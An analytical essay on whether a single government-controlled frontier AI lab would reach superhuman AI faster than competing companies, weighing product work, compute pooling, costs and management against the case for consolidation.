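# Would a faster public AI lab weaken the safety case for consolidating frontier AI?

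## The proposal for a single public AI lab and the dispute about speed

A frontier lab trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In the United States, these labs are competing private companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies run experiments and train new models, and they also build, sell and operate services for customers. Several aim to build superhuman AI, meaning AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Many writers call this superintelligence.

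One proposal for reducing the dangers of frontier AI is to replace the competing companies with a single government-controlled lab. Critics worry that a lab with no products to build would reach superhuman AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. Supporters reply that a lab without rivals could set its own pace.

### What consolidation would mean

In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether it would be a good idea to centralize western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can do. Centralizing means either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. By "western" they mostly mean American, since they count Google DeepMind as effectively a US company (most of its data centers are there) and expect no serious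 contender outside the US and China. Consolidation means reducing any one country's frontier developers to one in either of these ways. A public lab is a single frontier developer that a government owns or directs.

Centralization here depends on how many projects do pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of data. A reader of the post objected that sufficiently strict regulation, with one authority deciding who may train which models and how, amounts to centralization. Hadshar and Davidson disagreed because strict regulation would still leave several companies doing the training, whereas a single project would have sole control of a very powerful technology. The distinction also matters for the dispute about speed, because a regulator might be able to slow several companies down without merging them.

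Two other arrangements also keep AI labs separate. A government can contract with AI companies, as it does with arms manufacturers, or it can buy or seize part of their stock, which gives it votes and dividends. Even a government that fully owned two labs could run them side by side without merging them. Consolidation can also be private. In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs.

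In practice, governments move along this range gradually. The Cairo Review expects Washington to begin by monitoring labs through reporting rules and model evaluations, then require conditional permission for some training runs and releases, and then draw the labs into classified and military work. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if those steps failed or a crisis occurred. The analysis concluded that the United States was not close to formal nationalization. An executive order of June 2026 is near the mild end of the range. It rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary 30-day process for labs to show the government their models before release.

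### The safety case in brief

The first argument for consolidation concerns racing. When several projects are close together, each has a reason to hurry, because its competitors can catch up while it spends time on testing. According to Forethought, racing would do the most harm in the period between human-level and superhuman AI, when slowing down would help most and a race would make it hardest to do.

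The case for fewer projects does not have to rest on racing. In the discussion under Hadshar and Davidson's post, one commenter compared each attempt at AGI to a draw from an urn that holds some dangerous systems. If each project has an independent 5% risk of building an AI with harmful aims, the risk that at least one of three projects will do so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The 5% is only an illustration, and labs that use similar methods would tend to fail together, which would bring the 14% down. The reply in the same thread was that more projects also mean more attempts at getting safety right, and that a dangerous system is worse when no trustworthy ones exist alongside it.

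Another argument for a single project is security. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. A single project gives thieves fewer systems to break into and could draw on the government's best protection. The same commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. A spy agency might have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one central project. If it had to divide its effort among three companies, its chance against each might fall to 33%, but its chance of succeeding against at least one would still be 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. Hadshar and Davidson accept that one project would probably be harder to steal from if other things were equal. They doubt this condition would hold, because a national AGI project would attract heavier and earlier attacks, and because the government could protect several companies if it chose to.

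The last argument for a public lab is that its chain of command would make clear who decides. In mid-2026, for example, the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. According to The Cairo Review, the company, its cloud provider, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised a decision, and it remained unclear who had the authority to make it. In a public lab, elected officials would ultimately hold that authority. Many opponents fear this concentration of power most, and Hadshar and Davidson tentatively reject consolidation because of it, not because of speed.

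### Proposals from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before China. The recommendation, the first item in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), calls for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies and for priority access to supplies. It does not propose a single lab. "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies," commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025), adding that the original Manhattan Project had also worked through contracts with industry. Critics interpreted the proposal as more centralized. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) warned that a secret, military-led effort would concentrate power and lose public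 trust, and they recommended an open civilian program modeled on Apollo.

In a question-and-answer session on X in early 2026, while OpenAI was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon, Altman said that a government project might be a better way to build AGI, but he did not offer a plan for one. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) attributes his answers that day to a belief that an elected government should outrank unelected companies.

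On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it judged harmful. Sanders said the public "must have the ability to slow it down" in a release from his Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would leave the companies separate, but a single shareholder with half the votes in each might be able to slow them all at once. President Trump also spoke that June of public stakes in AI companies, and by early July OpenAI had offered a 5% stake, according to news reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

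Two calls for full nationalization followed. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposed turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandoned them. On October 30, the journalist Spencer Ackerman published *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Some readers took the column for a bailout plan. Ackerman answered that the owners should get nothing when he reissued it on November 2 as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He proposed nationalizing the companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry.

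The argument over speed is about a single, publicly directed lab with no domestic competitor. The best-known proposals mostly don't call for consolidation in this strict sense. The Commission wanted contracts, Senator Sanders wants shares, and Schneier and Sanders want public ownership of two companies on one condition.

### The six premises

The worry about such a lab rests on three premises.

1. A public lab would drop product work, meaning the staff, computing power and management attention that companies now spend on building, selling and running AI services for customers.
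2. Dropping product work, together with pooling (putting the computing power of several developers under one project), would speed up capability growth, the rate at which the most able AI systems improve in calendar time.
3. Faster capability growth leaves less time to make AI safe.

The reply needs three others.

4. A consolidated lab would have no rival close enough to force its pace.
5. It would in fact slow down when safety required it.
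6. Competing companies cannot do the same.

The worry does not apply to every public lab. Schneier and Sanders would have a public lab continue the companies' product-oriented work, give up the pursuit of AGI and limit the resources used for training. Such a lab would hardly be faster than the companies it replaced. But rejecting premise 1 is not enough to answer the worry, since pooling might speed up a lab that still served customers.

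More important, the safety case can survive even if all three premises of the worry are true, because a public lab that could go faster could still choose to slow down at the moment that matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the competing companies would reach superhuman AI in 36 months without stopping, the nearest foreign rival in 40, and a public lab working flat out in 24. Consolidation would then bring superhuman AI 12 months closer, as the critics fear. But that speed would also give the lab a lead of 16 months, a lead being the time by which one developer reaches a given capability before its nearest rival. The lab could use the lead to slow down or pause for safety work. If it paused for 14 months, it would reach superhuman AI in month 38, still ahead of the foreign rival and two months later than the companies would have.

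The result reverses if the rival moves faster. Forethought points out that China might respond to an American merger by centralizing its own development. If that cut the rival's time from 40 months to 30, the public lab's lead would shrink to six months. Even if the lab used the whole lead, superhuman AI would arrive by month 30, half a year sooner than the companies would have built it, so premise 4 would fail.

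The lab might also have a lead but not use most of it. If the lab with a 16-month lead pauses for only three months, it finishes in month 27 with 13 months of its lead unused. Premise 5 would then fail, for reasons that have little to do with rivals' actual capabilities. A government that created the lab to beat China may find it politically hard to pause, however far ahead the lab is.

Premise 6 compares the public lab with the alternative. If a regulator, or an agreement among the companies, could delay all the companies by three months, they would reach superhuman AI in month 39, later than the public lab in the favorable example and still ahead of the foreign rival. This would not make the public lab dangerous, but it would remove its advantage in total time, and the lab's supporters would have to show that it used the months better. Deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development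 in this way is called pacing, whether one developer does it alone or several do it by agreement. The case for consolidation is much stronger if companies are incapable of pacing.

If the reply fails, that would not affect the arguments about security and the chain of command, which do not depend on pace. A supporter could still hold that well-guarded weights and a clear line of authority are worth losing several months. That position is weaker than the one supporters usually take, because they would have to concede that consolidation brings superhuman AI closer and show that the other benefits outweigh that.

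## Whether product work slows research, and whether a public lab would drop it

The worry about a fast public lab assumes that customers slow research down. Serving them does take up chips, engineers and managers that could otherwise be used to build better models. But customers also pay for chips, and the companies' own researchers use some of the same tools every day. Whether a lab would speed up by dropping its products depends on which of these effects is larger, and over what period.

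### How the companies divide their chips

AI companies use computing power, or compute, in two main ways. Research compute runs experiments and trains new models. Inference compute runs finished models, mostly to answer customers' requests.

Only outside estimates are available for how OpenAI divides its compute between research and products. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between research and inference for about one billion users, while research had a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also collected press reports that put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion, spread over several years, on research compute. By those figures, inference was about 30% of the total.

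These figures leave out OpenAI models running on Microsoft's servers for Microsoft's customers, a use that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes from OpenAI's own compute. Including it would raise the share of compute that serves customers, although OpenAI could hardly move Microsoft's chips to research. Firmer numbers may not come until OpenAI lists on the stock market. It has filed confidentially to do so, and by August it was considering a 2027 listing, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

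Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, so its accounts are easier to check. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of this went to research and development, and Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third served customers. For 2025, Epoch AI worked from press reports of $4.1 billion spent on training and a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. That margin implies $2.7 billion spent on inference, or about 40% of the combined spending on training and inference. The two years are not strictly comparable, since the 2025 numbers rest on projections made shortly before the year ended. Still, the share of Anthropic's compute that serves customers does not seem to have grown, even as its revenue multiplied.

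The share could rise if demand keeps outrunning supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing three- to fourfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand. But a company in that position can charge more or ration access instead of giving customers more chips. Anthropic seems to keep a good deal of compute for its own use. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said it could earn billions of dollars more in revenue if its employees stopped using its models, according to a summary of an interview in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

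A split between research and inference may also understate the resources that products use. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, points out that companies direct research resources toward commercial ends. Some of the research listed in the accounts therefore goes into work such as making a chatbot cheaper to run. A lab with no customers might skip part of that work, but it would not skip all of it, because cheaper inference also lets a lab run more AI agents on its own research.

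### Staff, management and deadlines

Product work's demands on a lab's attention are harder to measure than its use of chips. Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* gives the best account of what a product does to a research lab. OpenAI began with no product or business model and planned to publish research papers. Altman had wanted to run an AGI lab and did not expect to run a large consumer internet company. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, daily surges of new users broke the servers, and within about six months OpenAI went, in Altman's words, from "basically not a company to a whole big company". The interviewer suggested that this change helped explain why some well-known staff had left, since they had not joined to work on a consumer product.

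Altman did not claim that ChatGPT slowed OpenAI's research overall, and much of the disruption came from launching the product. The companies have since hired people to run their services, and the sales staff among them could not move into research if those services closed. The public lab would gain mainly from engineers who can do both product work and research, and from executives with one less business to manage.

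Release dates can also interfere with research, though documented cases are scarce. The clearest is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Its final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that scaling up the newer training methods further would have taken more time and compute, and that OpenAI probably chose not to wait because of market pressure. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, and it concerns a single training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 probably used more total compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

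Epoch AI examined three companies, including OpenAI, and found that final training runs made up a small share of their research compute. Frontier developers have many plausible ideas and spend heavily on experiments to find the ones that work. So a deadline that cuts a training run short does less damage than it would if the run were most of the research.

A company's research can also move ahead of its public products. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because, according to CNAS, it had found a dangerous number of previously unknown security flaws in software. ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5, although OpenAI had finished training the stronger GPT-4 in August 2022. Altman says the weaker model kept demand low enough for the company's systems to survive.

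### What products give back

The largest return from product work is money. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Revenue therefore covered the compute for both customers and research. If Downing's estimate of customers' share of compute is right, each dollar of compute used for customers in the first half of the year brought in more than five dollars of revenue. Moving that dollar to research would have cost the company that revenue.

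In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion, but the company fell back to an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It mainly blamed compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. It also took a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Revenue was still well above the cost of compute, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at nearly $10 billion for the quarter.

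OpenAI has relied more on investors. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). So a company can fund research well beyond what its revenue covers. But its investors presumably expect a share of future sales, and a company that announced it would never sell anything would need a different kind of investor. A few labs have tried this, including the startup Safe Superintelligence, which set out in 2024 to build superhuman AI without selling products along the way.

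Users also show a company what to build. Altman recalled that before ChatGPT, developers who tested OpenAI's models on a trial page kept trying to chat with them, which helped persuade the company to build a chatbot. This is stronger evidence that users reveal demand than that they help a lab discover how to make models more capable. A public lab could also learn some of the same things from a small group of testers.

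Coding tools are a better example because the product does research work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Claude Code writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to Podcast Digest. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. An engineer who improves Claude Code for customers is therefore also improving a tool the lab uses itself.

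This weakens the case that dropping products would free much engineering time. A public lab could drop consumer features, advertising and billing, but it would still want excellent coding agents, and would have to build them without complaints and bug reports from paying programmers. As AI does more of the research, the share of product work that a lab can drop without hurting itself probably shrinks.

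### From compute to months

A simple formula turns the split of chips into time. Let x be the share of compute that serves customers, and let research compute grow g-fold each year. Moving every customer chip to research multiplies research compute by 1/(1−x). Without the move, research compute would have grown by the same factor after m months, where g^(m/12) = 1/(1−x). Solving for m gives the gain:

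m = 12·ln(1/(1−x))/ln(g)

If half of a lab's chips serve customers, moving them to research doubles its research compute. If research compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so the lab gains six months.

OpenAI's numbers for 2025 are close to this example. Its compute roughly quadrupled that year, and half of it served customers. But g is the growth rate of research compute alone. If the research share fell from about 70% to 50% while total compute quadrupled, research compute grew only 2.9-fold, and the gain rises to almost eight months.

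Anthropic would gain less. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Less than a third of Anthropic's chips serve customers, so it would gain at most three and a half months by dropping product work.

Neither company's compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for long. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If growth in the labs' compute fell to 2.5-fold a year, a given increase in research compute would put a lab more months ahead, because reaching the same level through normal growth would take longer.

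| Case | Share serving customers (x) | Yearly growth (g) | Gain in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025, growth of all compute | 50% | 4 | 6.0 |
| OpenAI, 2025, growth of research compute | 50% | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | 4 | 4.4 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | under 33% | 4 | under 3.5 |
| OpenAI's split, growth at the pace of chip sales | 50% | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| Anthropic's split, growth at the pace of chip sales | under 33% | 2.5 | under 5.3 |

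The calculation assumes that chips can be moved from product work to research. That seems reasonable, at least for Anthropic, which has built software to move its work among several makers' chips, as Forlini describes. A more serious problem is that the table measures months of compute growth, while capability growth also depends on researchers, ideas and the time experiments take. Those do not double when the number of chips does, so the gain in capability would be smaller than the table's figures.

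The gain would also arrive gradually if progress depends on all the experiments a lab has ever run, not just on those it can run today. Suppose a lab's research compute grows fourfold a year. A one-time doubling would then put the lab about three and a half months ahead of its old path after half a year and nearly five months ahead after a full year. The lead would approach six months only later.

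The gain would be larger if a fifth of OpenAI's research compute serves commercial aims, because only 40% of its chips would then be used for capability research. Moving all of them to that research would multiply that share by 2.5 and gain about eight months, even at fourfold annual growth. Nobody outside the company knows the actual fraction. A gain of three to nine months seems a fair range for the compute alone, with the lower end more likely for a lab like Anthropic.

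### How lost revenue could reverse the gain

Moving customer chips to research gives a lab a one-time increase in research compute, but doesn't make that compute grow faster afterward. To stay several months ahead, the lab must keep its total stock of chips growing as fast as it would have with customers.

Suppose it does not, and that without sales the lab's compute grows only g′-fold a year. The gain in research compute from dropping customers then lasts 12·ln(1/(1−x))/ln(g/g′) months, after which the lab has less research compute than if it had kept them. Take a lab that used half its compute to serve customers and would otherwise have grown its compute fourfold a year. If growth drops to threefold, the gain lasts 29 months. If growth drops to twofold, it lasts 12 months, and if the lab can buy no new chips at all, it lasts six. For a lab that used a third of its compute to serve customers,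 a drop from fourfold to twofold growth erases the gain in seven months.

A lab that drops its customers would run short of chips later, but this matters less if superhuman AI is close. A lab that expects to finish within a year might rationally drop them, while a lab with five years to go would usually be foolish to. The critics' worry that product work slows research is therefore strongest near the end of development, when a short burst of extra research would matter most.

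The comparison path may flatten too. In August 2026, Epoch AI set out the natural expectation that revenue growth slows as companies approach the size of the world's largest firms. If sales could no longer pay for fourfold growth, a public lab would lose less by giving them up.

A government could replace the revenue, but at current rates it would need a lot of money. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, and OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold, their combined spending would pass $300 billion a year later. A government that took over Anthropic would also take on its contracts, unless it canceled them. According to Nolan, the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) emphasizes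 in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Money may not be the main constraint in the short run. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic's building plans, listed in Epoch AI's work on AI finances, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A lab with reserves like that could operate without customers for a while. But investors provided the money when sales were growing very fast, so we can infer little from the finding about how a lab that had given up sales would fare after that.

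### Whether a public lab would be free of products

Only some designs for a public lab would drop product work, although most of the worry depends on a government doing so. The clearest example is the "Pre-Training Project" suggested by Tom Davidson, coauthor of the Forethought note on consolidation. A single project would do all pre-training and assess the resulting models for catastrophic risks. It could also do the later training needed for that work, including the training that turns a model into an agent for AI research. Davidson would forbid it to do anything else. More than five private companies would adapt its models to particular uses, build products and sell access.

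Davidson aims to limit the project's power. If it cannot sell services, it cannot charge monopoly prices or spend large profits on lobbying. He is not sure the limits would hold. As a side effect, the project would fit premise 1 almost perfectly, since it would have no customers and would be explicitly allowed to build AI that does AI research.

Even so, a public lab would not automatically gain the months in the table. Customers would still want AI services, and the companies providing them would need chips. Suppose OpenAI became the Pre-Training Project and handed its customers to private firms, along with the half of its compute that serves them. Its managers would have fewer distractions, but its research compute would not change. To gain the six months, the government would have to keep those chips for the project and leave the companies to find others or turn users away. The project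 would also need income. The companies could pay it license fees, but it would then still depend indirectly on product sales.

Public-utility designs, such as Schneier and Sanders's plan with its product-oriented public agencies, keep the products inside the public lab or close to it. Davidson and Hadshar also consider a single project that lets many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. They warn that such arrangements would be easier to abandon than ordinary competition, because they would depend on policy, whereas a company that stops selling to the public may not survive. This weakness also affects speed, because a public lab might serve customers for years and then give all its chips to research in a crisis or near the critical threshold (the point at which AI can replace the best human AI researchers). A few months matter most at such times, and the lab can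 then most easily do without the revenue.

A lab with no domestic competitor would have a reason to keep selling, because a monopoly can charge more than a company with rivals. Price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Nolan suggests that competitors' cheaper models may have been behind them. Without competitors, a lab could keep that money. On the other hand, Davidson and Hadshar observe that competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less. A single project would face much less of that pressure and would not need to sell its most advanced systems just to keep up.

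Together, these incentives suggest a lab that sells less at higher prices, and such a lab might be faster than one that sells nothing. Suppose it doubles its prices and use falls by 40%. Its revenue rises by a fifth. If customers had been using half its chips, they now need only 30%, so research compute grows by 40%, which is worth about three months at fourfold yearly growth. That is about half the time it would gain by dropping products altogether, and it has more sales revenue to spend on new chips instead of none. Premise 1 would be false for this lab, but the critics would still have reason to worry about its speed.

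A public owner might prefer low prices, since voters are also customers. Demand for tokens is growing so fast that a lab selling access at cost could easily end up using more of its chips to serve users than OpenAI does now, which would slow its research. The government would also have its own needs. CNAS counts government as one of the four markets that AI companies pursue, alongside businesses, consumers and internal uses. Military and intelligence agencies could ask a government-owned lab for special versions, technical support and guaranteed capacity. This product work would also use up chips and engineers, but it would bring in no outside money because the government would be both buyer and owner.

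## How pooling, bureaucracy and lost competition change the speed

Besides dropping products, a public lab could speed up by pooling the companies' chips. Pooling involves more chips, but it also means reorganizing the companies whose staff know how to use them.

### How large a national project could get

Berg and Ho (2025) give the fullest estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* They consider a US government project that takes over private AI resources and spends on compute the same share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program received at its peak. They estimate that it could train a model with 2×10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest model known when they wrote.

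Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. They first assumed that the United States would spend $244 billion a year, matching Apollo's peak share of GDP, for three years, with 80% going to hardware and chips delivering 30% more computing power per dollar each year. A 100-day run using the chips at 40% of their top speed would reach 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP. They also extended the trend in Nvidia's US sales, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) and a run of about 3×10²⁹ FLOP. Without the project, companies would reach that scale around the end of the decade, so the project would get there about two years early.

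The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the country could supply it, since developers had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants for 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority. They assumed ample money and political support, and warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

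Nobody has started such a project, but the chips for one have arrived faster than Berg and Ho projected, partly because they counted only Nvidia's chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of compute since 2022 at 72%, which implies roughly 14 million in the United States. If growth stayed close to 2025's threefold rate, the US total passed 27 million during 2026, about a year earlier than projected.

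Power capacity has also grown quickly, but it is spread over many sites. Some analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. The largest single site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had only about one gigawatt in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Berg and Ho tested the hardest case, with all 27 million H100-equivalents in one place, but Epoch AI expects the largest site to hold about 3.5 million by the end of 2027. A national project would therefore have to split its training run among many sites.

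Training runs have lagged furthest behind. The largest one known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly above Grok 3, though companies publish little about their runs and there may be larger ones. Going from Grok 4 to 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be a 400-fold jump. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has historically scaled up about 100-fold between whole generations of GPT. Developers also have to run experiments before they commit to a giant run because, as Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explained in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it bets that much compute on them. Berg and Ho raise the same problem and suggest that it helps explain why GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than expected.

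A 100-day run that ends by December 31, 2027 has to begin by late September. The country probably has enough chips for it, but no merger is under way and nobody has done the preparatory experiments, so the deadline now looks impossible to meet.

### What pooling alone would add

Berg and Ho's other estimate is more relevant to consolidation because it covers merging existing compute, which requires no new money. They calculate that merging would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it has now, which would move scaling forward by about a year.

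Later data support a slightly lower figure. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. Together they used 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. The estimates are uncertain, especially for DeepMind, which may have used from 1 million to 2.5 million.

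The table compares several kinds of pooling with the research compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, when about half its chips served customers. It assumes that, without pooling, compute would have grown fourfold a year.

| What the public lab controls | Research compute, as a multiple of the leader's | Gain in months of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Five labs, still serving customers with half their chips | 3.5 | 11 |
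| Five labs, with no customers | 7 | 17 |
| All working AI chips in the US, half of them for research | 6.6 | 16 |
| Two equal labs that hold nearly all frontier compute, still serving customers | 2 | 6 |

The third row is possible because the five labs together use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs cloud services, smaller developers' models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media. A government that wanted these chips would have to take them from their current users. Most of the chips the labs use also belong to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use, and five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Merging the labs would therefore give the government leases, and it would still have to bargain with the cloud companies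 or order them to cooperate.

The last row shows where the market may be going. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest of the industry, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of one data center, Colossus 1, and part of a second from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. Rentals like this already pool some compute. The more compute the top two labs collect on their own, the less a government gains by merging all the labs.

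Pooling also doesn't immediately increase the country's research compute. The gain comes from running larger experiments than any one company could, sharing secrets that the companies now keep from each other, and avoiding duplicate experiments. Nobody outside the labs knows how much duplication there is now. And chips may not be what limits the largest training runs. Epoch AI found that companies kept building data centers even as the growth of training runs slowed, which left them with more compute relative to the size of their runs.

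Differences among the labs also suggest that progress depends on more than compute. Meta's lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 it was still spending heavily to catch up. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it much better than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether a government would add money or only merge

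The largest US technology companies were set to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, around 2% of US GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). By comparison, spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and NASA's spending during Apollo peaked at 0.8%.

An Apollo-sized program would therefore add only about 36% to what the companies spend. Even if all the money went into extra chips, 36% more compute equals less than three months of growth when compute grows fourfold a year. Some of the money would just raise prices. The cost of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026 because demand was strong, and a government with $244 billion to spend would add to that demand.

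$244 billion is still an enormous budget for a single lab, almost five times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A public lab with that much money could buy new chips that would otherwise go to cloud customers and advertising systems. Its computing power would grow quickly even if the country's total hardly changed. So a government could add to the effect of a merger, mainly by redirecting chips, but only if Congress funded it every year.

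The government has little compute of its own to contribute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private companies' AI supercomputers had outpaced those of governments and universities. Public programs can also be slow to build. In June 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips, and the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in its plan for AI "gigafactories". By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, while the Commission still hadn't issued its formal call for proposals. Construction of the gigafactories had not begun a year after the first expressions of interest. The comparison is a little unfair to a US public lab, which would inherit working data centers and would not have to satisfy 27 countries.

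A government could help more by saving time. US data centers take about 24 months to go from approval to running chips, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a typical project more than doubling its electricity price would. Faster permits and grid connections would speed up a public lab, but the US government could give private companies the same help without merging them.

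### What would slow a merged lab

Building a single organization would take up researchers' time. The five labs have different code, internal tools and ways of choosing experiments, and they use several makers' chips. Until managers had settled whose systems to keep, researchers would spend part of their time moving their work or defending it. A project that required security clearances from the start would also lose some of its best people for months or for good, because US clearances are generally open only to citizens and the labs employ many foreign researchers. It could reduce the damage by requiring clearances only for its most sensitive work.

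Pay and working conditions could drive out other staff. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry, calls the workforce the biggest hurdle for public AI. His *A critique of the call for public AI* responds to a 2024 Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposal that imagined "more affordable mission-driven staff", an idea he finds absurd. Companies pay AI experts far more than governments do, and Lockwood thinks matching their salaries would not be enough without a clear mission and a workplace that supports its strongest performers. He also worries about federal oversight and compliance rules, which he says make organizations less agile. Private bidding for talent has grown since then, and in 2025 Meta offered researchers enormous pay packages.

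Lockwood assumes that private labs remain and can hire people away, but none would remain after a full consolidation. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post argued that a single employer could pay researchers less, and that lower costs and monopoly prices would help it reach AGI sooner. But many of these researchers are rich enough to stop working, and others could start companies in neighboring fields or move abroad. A public lab can also avoid civil-service pay by having outside contractors run it for the government, as they do at the Department of Energy's laboratories, which Lockwood praises. Such a lab could keep much of a company's staff and pay scale.

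Another commenter made the strongest case about management, arguing that research speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to promote, which experiments to drop and how to fix a failing training run. With several competing companies, the frontier moves at the pace of the best-run one. A single project depends on its own management, and if it is badly run, it could make less progress than a good lab with a tenth of the budget. Davidson and Hadshar's side tentatively agreed in reply that centralizing was more likely to slow progress, but said they might change their minds if the central project had a lot more compute.

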